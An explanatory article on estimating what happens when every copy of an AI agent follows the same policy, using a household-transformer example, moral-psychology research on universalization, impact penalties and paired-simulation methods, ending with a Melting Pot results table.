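# Estimating what happens if every AI agent adopts the same policy: simulation, mean-field models and impact penalties

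## What it means to ask what happens if every instance acts alike

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions on someone's behalf, and a developer can run thousands or millions of copies of one agent. Some actions are harmless when one copy takes them but do great harm when every copy does. One way to catch such actions in advance is to estimate the result of universal adoption, in which every copy in a stated population follows the same rule. Moral philosophers have long asked "What if everyone did that?", and psychologists have modeled how ordinary people ask it too. The World Economic Forum's *How 'universalization' could help us make more sustainable decisions* (2020) illustrates this work with someone deciding whether to wear a mask early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Universal adoption is less hypothetical for AI agents, since copies of one program may well behave alike.

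In a hypothetical example, a thousand households share one electricity transformer. Each household has an agent that runs its appliances and can move a 1 kW load to the cheapest hour of the night, which gains the household 1 unit of value. If more than 300 of these loads run at once, the transformer burns out for good and every household loses 10 units.

When a single agent moves its load, its household gains 1 and nobody loses anything. When all thousand agents move their loads, the households gain 1,000 in total but lose 10,000, a net loss of 9,000, or 9 each.

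| Loads already moved | Total value to all households | Change if one more agent moves its load |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 299 | 299 | +1 |
| 300 | 300 | −9,999 |
| 301 | −9,699 | +1 |
| 999 | −9,001 | +1 |

This is a threshold problem, in which a few agents can act without harm, but harm follows once their number passes a limit. It differs from the standard tragedy of the commons, where each act does more harm than good on its own. In the textbook section *Social Impact*, for example, each of 100 people can drive, which gains the driver 10 and does 100 in environmental damage, or 1 per person. Each driver gains by driving, but if all of them drive, everyone ends up at −90. A driver who cared about the whole group would see the problem with a single trip, whereas an agent in the transformer example could care about all thousand households equally and still find nothing wrong with moving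 its load.

The example has a close counterpart in real power networks. *Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks* (Hein, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a rural German network with 99 connection points on one transformer. In the simulation, 30% of the connection points had an electric car and 30% had a heat pump, and each device minimized its own cost against the same electricity price. In winter, the load on the transformer peaked at 253% of its capacity. The peak was 78.5% when the cars instead started charging at random times and the heat pumps simply followed demand. The heat pumps were deliberately made identical and oversized to stress the network, so the 253% is better read as a warning than as a prediction for a typical street.

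### The universalized estimate

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation an agent can observe. "Always move the load" and "move it with probability one quarter" are both policies. An instance is one running copy of an agent. Researchers often model many instances acting together as a Markov game, in which all the agents act at each step and their joint action determines, possibly with some randomness, the next state of the world and each agent's reward. In the transformer example, the state is either "intact" or "burnt out", and no action leads from "burnt out" back to "intact". A rollout is one simulated run of such a model over a fixed number of steps.

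The baseline is the comparison case against which one measures an effect, for instance every agent leaving its load where it was. Write W for whatever measure of outcomes the designer has chosen, π for the policy under examination and b for the baseline policy. The universalized estimate is then

W(π, …, π) − W(b, …, b),

with one slot in each bracket for every instance in the population. Where chance plays a part, W is an average over many rollouts. If W adds up the households' gains and losses, the estimate for "always move the load" is −9,000 − 0 = −9,000.

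Agents that share a policy can still take different actions. If every agent moves its load with probability one quarter, about 250 loads move on a typical night, the transformer survives and the households gain about 250. That beats both "always move" and "never move". It works only if the agents randomize independently, and current language models may not. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, put agents in groups of four and had each decide whether to join an activity, with a target participation rate of one third. The prompt did not ask for random choices. When all four agents saw the same identifying number, 91% of the groups running GPT-6 Sol and 88% of those running Gemini 3.8 Flash were unanimous, compared with 19% and 22% for independent choices. The average participation rate stayed about the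 same, so a test that measured only that rate in single agents would have missed the problem. A thousand household agents that behaved this way would all move their loads together on about one night in four, and the first such night would destroy the transformer.

Governments already write rules for every instance at once. In Britain, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021), as originally made, require car charge points to operate with a random delay of up to 600 seconds, which spreads out when the cars start charging. A policy that includes randomness still needs checking at full scale, because this delay would not protect the transformer in the example if each load runs for the full hour. All thousand loads would be running after ten minutes.

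### Forecasts and marginal effects

The universalized estimate differs from a forecast of what other agents will do because it assumes that they all act alike. Suppose an agent has good reason to think that only 40 others will move their loads tonight. It would forecast that moving is safe and that the households will gain 41 in total. The universalized estimate would still be −9,000, the total if everyone moves.

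*Universalizability Done Right*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason to prefer the forecast as a guide. Drawing on the philosopher Donald Regan, it argues that a good plan has to work given who is actually willing to cooperate and what the independent agents will do regardless. If only 41 households will ever move their loads, a ban on moving loses 41 units and gains nothing.

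The objection is fair when a single agent among strangers asks the question, but it has much less force for a designer. A designer who ships one policy to a thousand households knows what the instances will do because the policy determines it. For the instances under the designer's control, universal adoption is the forecast. An intermediate case is an agent that believes but does not know that the others run its own policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) shows how to write such a belief into an agent's starting assumptions, by giving very high credence to the hypothesis that both players in a prisoner's dilemma implement the same policy. That is still a belief about the others, whereas the universalized estimate is made by stipulating that they all adopt the policy, whatever they are actually like.

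The marginal effect is the difference one agent's action makes when every other agent's behaviour is held fixed. The last column of the table shows that it is +1 in every row but one. It is +1 even when all the others have already moved, because by then the transformer is lost whether or not the last agent moves. The thousand marginal effects at that point add up to +1,000, while the true collective effect is −9,000.

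Engineers use marginal effects to steer groups of agents. *Randomization to Balance Performance under Nominal and Compromised Communication* (2026) describes a scheme that rewards each agent for the change in W due to its presence. If the agents can observe one another, every best joint outcome is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its action alone. Applied to the households, the scheme makes the good outcome of 300 moved loads stable, but it also makes the disaster of a thousand moved loads stable, so agents that all care about the total can still get stuck there.

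### Why limits on single agents need not limit the total

In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) define a side effect as an undesired effect that an agent's actions have in addition to the intended ones. They warn that design decisions that look innocuous in early testing may matter a great deal once a system is widely used. The usual technical remedy is an impact penalty, which lowers an agent's reward when it changes the world too much. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) summarizes two such penalties: relative reachability, which penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach, and attainable utility preservation, which penalizes it for changing how well it could pursue other goals.

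A penalty of this kind is close to zero for one household's agent if the other 999 leave their loads unchanged, because the transformer stays intact and every state remains reachable. Each of the thousand agents gets the same result when assessed this way, so all of them are cleared to act.

Alex Turner, who developed attainable utility preservation, holds that a good definition of low impact would ensure that several low-impact agents interacting do not produce more than the sum of their separate impact budgets. The transformer example violates this requirement. If impact is measured as damage to the transformer, each agent alone has an impact of 0, so the sum is 0, but their joint impact is the loss of the transformer.

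A designer who meets Turner's requirement also has to make each agent's budget small enough for the size of the population. The drivers in the textbook example meet the requirement exactly, since 100 trips do 100 times the damage of one, and the result is still ruinous.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, study a physical version of the problem, in which warehouse robots carry large shelves. One robot can pass through a narrow corridor without causing trouble, but several at once block it for human workers. The robots' models don't include this effect, so the corridor can be blocked even when each robot does its job perfectly. Rustagi and Saisubramanian therefore penalize the robots' joint state and divide the penalty among the robots according to their share of the blame. In a trial with two real robots on a related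 delivery task, the share of states with side effects fell from about 40% to about 10%. Their simulations included up to 100 agents, but used a penalty that rises quickly for the first few robots and then levels off. A harm that starts suddenly at the 301st agent is a different and probably harder case.

Good behaviour by each instance doesn't guarantee a good outcome for the population either. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that a guarantee about one model does not carry over to a group of them, and that side effects are much harder to avoid in open social settings than in controlled ones. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a case in which the best choice for one instance is wrong for the population. If all copies make the same bet on an uncertain environment, one bad outcome eliminates them all.

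### The choices behind an estimate

The estimate depends on which agents count as part of the population. Suppose two companies each supply agents to 200 of the households. Each company estimates the effect of universal adoption among its own instances, assumes that no other loads move, and gets +200. Together they move 400 loads, and the households end up at −9,600. So the population should probably include every agent likely to act in the same way, whoever sells it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) defines the population fairly broadly, as all instances that inherit a policy from the same model family or training recipe. Its main model also assumes that these instances choose independently, but results from Ezaki and colleagues cast doubt on that assumption for some AI models.

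How the world responds can matter even more. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) criticizes AI research for treating an agent's environment as independent of the agent's policy, when people, institutions and other AI systems all adapt. This adaptation can improve the outcome, as it can with electric cars. In *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, Hirth (2026) simulated 100 households, half of them with a car that charges when power is cheap. With prices held fixed, the local peak rose by 260%, after adjustment for higher consumption. When nationwide charging could raise prices in the cheap hours, charging spread out and the peak rose by only 5%. Of the 38 earlier simulation studies that Hirth reviewed, 34 held prices fixed.

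Hirth's result implies that universal adoption can be milder than partial adoption, so an estimate at full scale is not necessarily the worst case. New peaks are still possible where car ownership is above the national average, presumably because demand from a few streets can concentrate in the same cheap hours without moving the national price much. Hirth expects these peaks to be far smaller than the ones in most earlier studies.

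The designer must also choose the outcome measure W. A designer who counts only electricity bills will get +1,000 for "always move the load" and deploy it. Choosing W includes choosing the length of the rollout, since a simulation that stops before the transformer overheats shows only savings.

The estimated effect of every instance acting alike also depends on the baseline. In the simulations by Hein and colleagues, the 253% peak is 6.7 times the peak with no electric cars or heat pumps, 3.2 times the peak with random charging times, and 1.8 times the peak when every car starts charging at six in the evening, or on arrival if that is later. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (2026) compares what an agent gets when everyone follows their individually best plan with what it could get if the others did nothing. For a household in the transformer example, these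 values are −9 and +1.

The estimated effect of mass adoption sometimes depends almost entirely on the baseline. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, estimate what happens to originality when many people take ideas from one AI model. People working without AI also repeat each other, so Azad and Baten count only the similarity above that human level. In their model, mass adoption does no harm without this excess similarity, but any excess causes a loss that grows with the number of users until it wipes out the whole value of being distinctive. The three models they measured, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all showed an excess on stories, slogans and unusual uses for common objects. These measurements come from the models' own outputs, so applying them to a population of human users relies on the theory.

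### What researchers have tested

As of early December 2026, no published system appears to estimate the result of universal adoption, use that estimate in an impact penalty and assign each agent a share of the penalty. Most of the parts exist separately, but nobody has shown that they work together. Psychologists have compared a model of universalization with people's moral judgments, engineers have simulated whole populations under one rule, and Rustagi and Saisubramanian have tried a joint side-effect penalty on robots.

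The closest existing method is the learning algorithm in *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, November 2026). Each agent learns the value of an action assuming that all agents take it, then picks the action it would want everyone to adopt. *Kant-Q* proves that the agents' value estimates converge to the same limit in symmetric Markov games, where all agents are interchangeable. In tests on a simulated fishery with up to 200 agents, the algorithm learned the best common action, while the comparison methods did worse. The paper presents the algorithm as a way to reach better outcomes in mixed-motive games, rather than as a limit on side effects. In a one-night version of the transformer example, an agent that chose between the two fixed actions in this way would leave its load alone. The transformer would survive, but the households would forgo the 300 units they could safely have had.

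## Counting who would act: the moral-psychology model of universalization

An agent running *Kant-Q* does not move its load even when few other households want theirs moved. Suppose only 200 of the thousand households would gain from cheaper power at night. All thousand agents could then have permission to move their loads, because only 200 would use it and the transformer can carry 300.

*The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) presents a model of human moral judgment based on counting who would act. In the model, people judge an action by imagining that everyone felt free to take it, then working out what would happen if everyone who wanted to take it did.

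### Why the model universalizes freedom

Levine and colleagues prefer the question "What if everyone felt free to do that?", for which they cite the philosopher Derek Parfit, to the usual "What if everybody did that?" Taken literally, the usual question would rule out harmless choices. Their example is becoming a dentist. Society would collapse if everyone became one, yet nobody concludes that dentistry is wrong. People already feel free to become dentists, and this does no harm because most don't want to.

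The number of interested parties, n_i, is the number of people who would take an action if they felt morally free to. It includes people who would like to act but hold back because they think it would be wrong.

The universalized estimate can distinguish an act from the freedom to act if the policy is chosen to reflect that difference. A thousand loads move if every instance follows "move the load", but only n_i move if every instance follows "move the load if the household wants it moved". If U(n) is the total value to everyone when n agents act, the universalized estimate for the second policy is U(n_i) − U(0), with nobody acting as the baseline.

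### The formula

People disagree about cases like these, so the model predicts how likely a person is to call the action acceptable:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ[U(0) − U(n_i)] + β))

The formula compares a world in which everyone feels bound not to act with one in which all the interested parties act. The probability gets closer to 1 as the second world gets better relative to the first.

The parameter τ sets how strongly the difference in value affects the judgment. If τ is zero, the difference has no effect, and if τ is large, even a small loss makes almost everyone object. Levine and colleagues call τ a temperature, but a higher τ makes choices less random, whereas a higher temperature makes them more random in most formulas of this type.

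The parameter β is a bias, which matters most when the two worlds are about equally good. If they are exactly equal, the probability of acceptance is 50% when β is 0, 27% when β is 1 and 73% when β is −1. A positive β describes someone who leans towards "unacceptable" when the worlds differ little.

In the transformer example, suppose τ = 0.01 and β = 0, values chosen only for illustration. With 200 interested households, U(0) − U(200) is −200 and the probability of acceptance is 88%. With 1,000 interested households, U(0) − U(1,000) is +9,000 and the probability is practically zero.

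### What rival models predict

Levine and colleagues tested the model on threshold problems because other theories of moral judgment make different predictions there. Someone who looked only at actual consequences would condemn a single armed robbery, but not a single act in a threshold problem.

They compared universalization with four rivals. In the table, n_a is the number of people actually acting. The last column assumes that none of the other interested parties will really act, which was true in all the experiments.

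| Model | What the judgment depends on | Effect of more people wanting to act |
|---|---|---|
| Universalization | U(0) compared with U(n_i) | Acceptance drops once n_i passes the threshold |
| Outcome-based | U(n_a) compared with U(n_a + 1) | None |
| Pessimistic outcome | U(n_i) compared with U(n_i + 1) | Acceptance drops near the threshold and recovers beyond it |
| Rule-based | Whether a rule forbids the act | None |
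| Norm-based | The share of people who think the act wrong | Acceptance may drop, but the position of the threshold makes no difference |

The pessimistic outcome model describes someone who expects everyone who is interested to act eventually, and who asks whether one more person would make things worse. In the transformer example, this person would object if exactly 300 other households were interested, because the 301st load burns out the transformer. If all 999 others were interested, the person would approve, because the transformer would burn out anyway. An agent that looks only at its own marginal effect makes the same mistake.

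The norm-based model is harder to separate from universalization. When people want to do something but refrain, an observer may infer that they think it is wrong. If more people are interested, the norm could then seem stronger and the action less acceptable, even if no one imagines what would happen if they all acted. Researchers can test the two models separately by changing the harm threshold while keeping the number of people who refrain the same.

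### The fishing experiments

The main experiments use a story about a lakeside town where 20 vacationers fish. A new hook lets each of them catch many more fish. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish population will certainly collapse. One vacationer, John, wants to use the hook. He has spoken to all the others, so he knows what they want, and he knows that none of them will use it.

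In one version, none of the others are interested in using the hook. In the other, all 19 would like to use it but have decided against it because they worry about the fish. John's action has the same actual effect in both versions, yet 76% of participants found it acceptable when nobody else was interested and only 44% when everyone was. Neither the outcome-based model nor the rule-based model predicts this gap. The pessimistic outcome model also fails, because 19 users would already far exceed the threshold and John's hook would make no difference.

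To test the norm-based model, Levine and colleagues kept the neighbors' behavior the same and changed the threshold. All the neighbors were interested in the hook but had a personal commitment to traditional fishing, and they didn't know that the hook could cause harm. When the fish population would collapse if more than five people used the hook, 51% of participants accepted John's action. When no number of hooks could harm the fish population, 93% accepted it.

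Part of that 42-point gap may have a simpler explanation, because removing the threshold also removes any worry that John's own hook might do damage. When Levine and colleagues later asked people directly about the consequences, 14.6% thought that one person using the hook would leave the fishermen worse off.

Another experiment avoids this problem by including a threshold in every version. Each participant judged six cases, in which 0, 2, 7, 8, 13 or 19 other people were interested in using the hook. For some participants the fish died out once seven people used it, and for others once thirteen did. Acceptance fell fastest where the number of interested people passed the threshold in the participant's version. A statistical model that included the threshold's position predicted the answers better than one that used only the number of interested people (p = 0.013). This result is hard to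 explain by norms alone.

People also endorse this reasoning when they see it written down. Levine and colleagues showed participants short stories about wrongdoing and asked which explanations were convincing. For threshold problems, 77% of responses endorsed "because if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad", while 32% endorsed an appeal to unfairness and 20% an appeal to harm. But 52% of responses also endorsed the "if everyone did that" explanation for stories about acts such as hitting someone, so its appeal was not limited to threshold problems.

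### Whose welfare counts

In the original story John fishes, so a collapse would hurt him too. Participants might have objected only because John's action would defeat his own purpose if everyone copied it, which is how some followers of Kant understand universalization. Levine and colleagues therefore wrote a version in which John runs a motorized tour boat, so his business doesn't depend on the fish. A new motor oil would raise his profits and those of the fishermen, but if too many people use it, the fish die.

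Acceptance still fell, from 71% when the fishermen had no interest in the oil to 42% when they all did, about as large a drop as in the fishing version. A separate group understood the story as intended, with 88% thinking John would be no worse off if everyone used the oil, but only 14% thinking the same of the fishermen. People who universalize therefore seem to consider everyone the outcome affects. For the transformer, this supports an outcome measure that counts all thousand households, including those that never want to move a load.

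The result doesn't show how participants combined people's interests. They may have added up gains and losses, or imagined an arrangement that everyone could agree to, and Levine and colleagues note that their study cannot distinguish the two.

### How well the numbers fit

The predictions depend on U, and participants may not picture U exactly as the story describes it. Someone who reads that the fish are safe up to a certain number of hooks may still suspect that each hook does a little damage. Levine and colleagues therefore asked a new group to rate, from −50 to 50, how much better or worse off the fishermen would be with various numbers of hooks in use. The ratings dropped sharply at the threshold, as expected, but also sloped slightly downwards on either side of it.

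Putting these measured values into the formula improved its fit. Levine and colleagues compared fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is lower for a better fit and higher for each extra parameter. The AIC was 609 with the measured values and 621 with an idealized U that is flat on both sides of the threshold. Both versions have the same two parameters, so the difference of 12 means that the observed answers are about 400 times as probable with the measured values.

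That comparison used only the participants whose answers changed with the number of interested parties. The formula fits their answers well, but they were a minority of the participants.

### How common this reasoning is

In the experiment with six cases, 55% of participants found John's action acceptable every time and 18% found it unacceptable every time. The remaining 27% changed their answer as the number of interested parties changed. By this measure, only about a quarter of participants universalized, even though the problem was designed to elicit it. Most of the others answered as if they considered only the actual outcome or only whether a rule existed.

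The 27% is a rough figure. A person could universalize and still give the same answer six times because of a strong bias, while someone else could change answers for reasons unrelated to universalizing. Levine and colleagues also excluded half of their 700 recruits for failing control questions, and 394 of 1,000 in the experiment that produced the 76% and 44%. The percentages therefore describe people who understood and accepted the fairly artificial premise that many people want to act and none of them will.

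Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) found a much higher share in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*. People rated simulated scenes in which one character leaves a queue for water, and a measure of universalization helped to predict the ratings of 64% of participants. Their 100-point scale could pick up a slight influence, whereas the fishing experiment registered a change only when someone switched between "acceptable" and "unacceptable". Both results may therefore be right, because many people may give some weight to what would happen if everyone felt free to act, even if it changes the verdict of fewer of them.

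*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) also studied queues, at a deli, an airport and a single bathroom. According to the review *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025), participants answered several questions about the consequences of cutting in line, and their answers about what would happen if such line-cutting were always allowed had the strongest negative correlation with acceptability. Le Pargneux considers the field to be in its infancy and lists cultural differences among the open questions.

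Children show a weaker version of the pattern. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had argued that people reason this way only as adults, and usually only after training in philosophy. Levine and colleagues told children aged 4 to 11 about a boy who wants to take a rock from a path for his collection. In one version he is the only child who wants a rock, and in the other all the children do but have decided to leave the path intact. According to MIT News' *How we make moral decisions*, most children thought it wrong to take a rock if everyone wanted one and fine if only one child did.

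The difference between the two versions was real but modest. Of the 180 children who judged both, 143 gave the same answer twice, 26 accepted the act only when interest was low, and 11 accepted it only when interest was high.

The adult data suggest that designers should not rely on majority opinion to teach an AI agent this behavior. In the experiment with six cases, most participants approved of John's action no matter how many others were interested. An agent trained to reproduce the majority verdict in those cases would never learn to hold back, so a designer who wants the agent to universalize probably has to build the comparison in.

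### A procedure for an artificial agent

Levine and colleagues tested their model as a description of human judgment, and Le Pargneux lists the use of such reasoning in artificial agents as an open question. The model nevertheless translates easily into steps that a program could follow:

1. List everyone in a position to take the action, including agents from other suppliers.
2. Estimate what each of them would gain or lose by taking it.
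3. Count those who would act if they felt free to. This gives n_i.
4. Estimate U(n_i) and permit the action only if it is at least as good as U(0).

The parameters τ and β describe how human answers vary. An agent doesn't need them to check which of the two worlds is better.

If 200 households want their loads moved, U(200) is +200 and the agent may move its load, so the procedure recovers value that assuming identical actions would lose. If all 1,000 want it, U(1,000) is −9,000 and the agent must leave the load alone, even on a night when nobody else will act. This is the same answer *Kant-Q* gives, and the households again forgo 300 units.

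They lose those units because the model compares only two worlds, one where nobody acts and one where everyone who wants to does. It can also be too permissive for the same reason. Suppose each household lost only 0.9 units instead of 10 when the transformer burnt out. If all thousand loads moved, the households would gain 1,000 units and lose 900, so the model would permit the move. A limit of 300 loads would leave them 300 units better off instead of 100, and the transformer would not burn out. A designer can avoid both problems by testing more policies, such as a lottery for 300 places.

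The agent also needs to describe the action at the right level of generality. Levine and colleagues point out that a single act fits many rules. When John uses the hook on July 17, the rule to test might permit this for everyone at any time, for everyone on that date only, or only for people called John. An agent that chose its own description could pass almost any test by making the description narrow enough. A designer who ships one program is less able to do this, because the code determines which instances will act and when. But if each instance decides for itself what "the same action" means, it could again choose a description narrow enough to pass.

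Awad and colleagues describe universalization as slow thinking that requires a lot of resources and information. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an AI system choose among several methods of moral judgment by weighing the expected benefit of each against the resources it requires. The paper treats universalization as a highly simplified form of bargaining, in which the agent assumes in advance that everyone will follow one policy and would judge it by the same criterion. Universalization takes more resources than applying a fixed rule, but fewer than simulating in detail what each party would negotiate. According to the paper, it has already shown promise for cooperation among AI agents sharing a common resource.

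An agent can often save effort by studying U before estimating n_i. If U(n) never falls below U(0) for any n up to the whole population, the action passes regardless of n_i. For the transformer, the agent only needs to know whether n_i is above or below 300. A rough estimate is enough if n_i is around 50 or 900, but a more careful one is worth the effort if n_i is around 280.

The agent can keep its answer as a rule, which Levine and colleagues see as one of the advantages of universalizing. But a stored permission can become dangerous if more households want to use it. "Households may move their loads" is safe with 200 interested households, but not if electric cars become popular and another 101 want to charge at night.

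### Errors in the count

John knows n_i because he asked everyone and they answered honestly. An AI agent will usually have to estimate it, and counting those who already act can give a badly wrong estimate. In the high-interest version of the story, 19 people want to use the hook and none of them do, so an agent that counted hooks in use would get zero. Similarly, if a fleet of AI agents were under a rule against moving loads, their logs would show no moved loads, however many loads the agents would move if the designer lifted the rule.

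People's guesses tend to err in the other direction when the action is selfish. In *Beliefs versus Reality*, Martuza, Thorbjørnsen and Sjåstad combined 31 comparisons from experiments in which people could lie without risk, usually for a small sum of money. On average, participants overestimated the share of others who would lie by 13.6 percentage points. About 64% guessed at least five points too high, while 25% guessed too low. Experience in management doesn't seem to help. Dolan (2026) reports in *New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie* that managers expected 55% of people to cheat in a dice game, about 25 points more than actually did.

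An error of 13.6 points is 136 of the thousand households. If 200 were really interested, the estimate would be 336, and the agent would refuse a permission worth 200 units. The comparison is inexact because the share of people who cheat is not quite n_i. Some honest participants probably wanted the money but held back on principle, and they would count as interested parties in the model. People's guesses may therefore be closer to n_i than to the rate of cheating.

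When an action helps others, the same pessimism leads people to underestimate how many others would take it. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) cites a survey finding that a large majority of people worldwide would give part of their income to climate action, but that people believe only 43% would. The paper reports that language models predict such beliefs well. This could mislead an agent estimating n_i, because accurately predicting people's beliefs about each other reproduces their mistakes.

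An agent could instead ask a language model what people want. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) compared a model's answer probabilities with the answers of real survey respondents. On two questions, one of them about medical debt, the model came within about 2 percentage points of the true share. On a question about the workplace, it gave 19.7% for an answer that 62.4% of women with traditional values had chosen. An error of 2 points would shift the transformer count by 20 households, while an error of almost 43 points would make the count useless. The agent can't tell from the model's answer alone how large the error is, so a designer needs to check it against real data from a similar population.

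A model that predicts individuals well can still get the total wrong, as *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations can worsen distributional fit* (2026) reports. Suppose each household on the transformer has a 35% chance of wanting its load moved, and nothing distinguishes one household from another. The best guess for every household is "no", which is right 65% of the time. Adding up those guesses gives an n_i of zero, but the true number is about 350, and the transformer would burn out. An agent should therefore add up probabilities rather than best guesses. The same paper also found that errors varied with age and political party, so an estimate that works for a whole country may fail for one street.

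*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) suggests that asking AI agents what they would do is a poor way to predict their behavior. Language models' reports about themselves had almost no value for predicting their measured behavior, with an average score of 0.04 across nine tests. Forecasts based on a model's measured history scored 0.30, which is better but still modest. The safer way to count interested AI instances is to lift the restriction in a test environment and see how many of them act.

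Kwon and colleagues infer what each person in the queue would do rather than asking them. Their model assumes self-interest, so a person who felt free to leave the line would do so if that meant getting water sooner. People's estimates of how things would go if everyone felt free to leave correlated strongly with the model's (r = 0.84). Their estimates also shifted with what happened to the one person who left, even when the layout stayed the same. A designer who watches a single household move its load without trouble could be misled in the same way.

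In the transformer example, wrongly permitting does far more harm than wrongly refusing. If 300 households are interested and the agent wrongly refuses, they forgo 300 units, but if 301 are interested and it wrongly permits, they lose 9,699. An agent should therefore average U over the plausible values of n_i, weighted by their probability, instead of evaluating U at its best guess of n_i.

Suppose a designer asks 100 randomly chosen households and 28 want their loads moved. The best guess for the whole population is 280, and U(280) is +280. But with a sample of that size, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 200 to 360, and there is roughly a 30% chance that it is above 300. Averaged over these possibilities, permission leaves the households nearly 3,000 units worse off. With a sample of 100, permission is worth giving only if about 20 or fewer say yes.

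Even a perfect survey can go out of date once people start to act. A household may want its electricity use moved to two in the morning, when power is cheap, but lose interest once hundreds of others do the same and push up the price. The value of n_i then depends on how many others act, so an agent can't find it by adding up separate wishes and has to work out how people would respond to one another.

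## Simulating a world in which every agent runs the same policy

A simulation can work this out step by step. Simulated households respond to the price, and their responses change the price. The simulation calculates how many loads are moved, so the designer doesn't have to assume a number. To study universal adoption, the designer gives every simulated agent the same policy and compares the outcome with a simulation of the baseline.

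### The procedure

1. Fix the population of N agents and the starting state, for instance a thousand households and an intact transformer.
2. Assign the policy π to every agent.
3. At each step, give each agent its own observation and its own random draws. Once all the agents have chosen, update the world.
4. Stop after H steps, the horizon, and score the outcome with W.
5. Run the same world with the baseline policy b and subtract its score.
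6. Do all this R times and average the differences.

In pseudocode:

```
function universalized_estimate(π, b, N, H, R):
    for r = 1 to R:
        d[r] = rollout(π, N, H, r) - rollout(b, N, H, r)
    return mean(d), stdev(d) / sqrt(R)

function rollout(policy, N, H, r):
    state = starting_state(r)
    total = 0
    for t = 1 to H:
        for i = 1 to N:
            obs = observe(state, i)
            action[i] = sample(policy(obs), draw(r, t, agent i))
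        state, value = step(state, action, draw(r, t, world))
        total = total + value
    return total
```

Each agent needs its own random draw. If all thousand agents shared one draw, the policy "move the load with probability one quarter" would move either every load or none.

With separate draws, more than 300 loads move on only about one night in 7,000, so a simulation of a single night will almost never show a burnout. Over a year, though, the transformer has about a 5% chance of burning out.

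### Sampling error

The average difference across R pairs of runs has a standard error of s/√R, where s is the standard deviation of those differences. Making the estimate ten times as precise therefore takes a hundred times as many pairs.

This formula can mislead when the harm is rare. Suppose every agent moves its load with probability 0.28. On a typical night about 280 loads move and the households gain 280 units. But on 7.5% of nights more than 300 loads move and cause a burnout, so the true average is a loss of about 470 units. With 10,000 one-night runs the standard error is about 26, which is small enough to show the loss clearly. With 20 runs, there is a one in five chance that no burnout occurs. The designer would then see an average gain of about 280 with a standard error of about 3, because the sample contains none of the nights that cause most of the variation.

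As a rule of thumb, if an event hasn't happened in R independent runs, its probability could still be as high as about 3/R, at 95% confidence. After 20 runs without a burnout, that limit is 15%, which is far too high a risk for a transformer that nobody can restore.

Some of the variation in W has nothing to do with the policy. Suppose the weather shifts the households' total by a standard deviation of 500 units a night, whatever the agents do. If the designer simulates 100 nights under π and 100 unrelated nights under b, the weather alone gives the difference a standard error of 71 units. If each pair of runs has the same weather, it cancels out. In general, the variance of the estimate is

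[Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀)] / R,

where Y₁ and Y₀ are the outcomes under the policy and the baseline. Anything that makes the paired outcomes rise and fall together reduces the error.

Programmers usually try to achieve this by starting both runs from the same random seed, which fixes the sequence of random numbers. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) explains why this often fails. In its example, a simulated epidemic with a placebo vaccine, the program draws one extra random number to check whether the vaccine worked, so every later event receives a different number than in the baseline. In the transformer simulation, "leave the load" needs no random draws, while "move with probability one quarter" needs a thousand a night. With a single sequence, the two runs would have different weather from the second night onwards.

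Buffalo and colleagues' remedy is to compute each random number from the identity of the event it decides, such as "household 12, night 40, move or not". The pseudocode above does this by labeling every draw. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, take a similar approach in disease models. Each kind of decision has its own stream of random numbers, and each agent has a fixed place in the stream. In some applications, this cut the number of simulations needed for a given precision more than tenfold. A designer can check the code by adding a placebo, a policy change that has no effect, and confirming that the outcome stays exactly the same.

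### Copying one agent into every seat

Melting Pot, DeepMind's set of test games for learning agents, includes a direct version of this procedure. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) uses the motivating example of a manufacturer of self-driving cars that doesn't know whether its cars will be rare or make up most of the traffic. The cars should therefore pass a universalization test, among other things.

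Leibo and colleagues train a separate agent for each of the N seats in a game, and the agents learn by playing together. The self-play score is the average reward per player when these agents play one another. In universalization mode, the program picks one of the trained agents at random and copies it into all N seats. Each copy still sees the game from its own position.

The results below come from three learning algorithms called OPRE, V-MPO and A3C. "Shared reward" means that Leibo and colleagues trained each agent on the group's average reward instead of its own.

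| Game | Algorithm | Self-play | One agent in every seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles | OPRE | 237.9 | 1.5 |
| Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles | V-MPO | 185.6 | 6.9 |
| Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles | A3C | 82.3 | 0.5 |
| Clean Up | V-MPO, shared reward | 188.6 | 13.5 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | V-MPO | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | V-MPO, shared reward | 65.7 | 65.9 |

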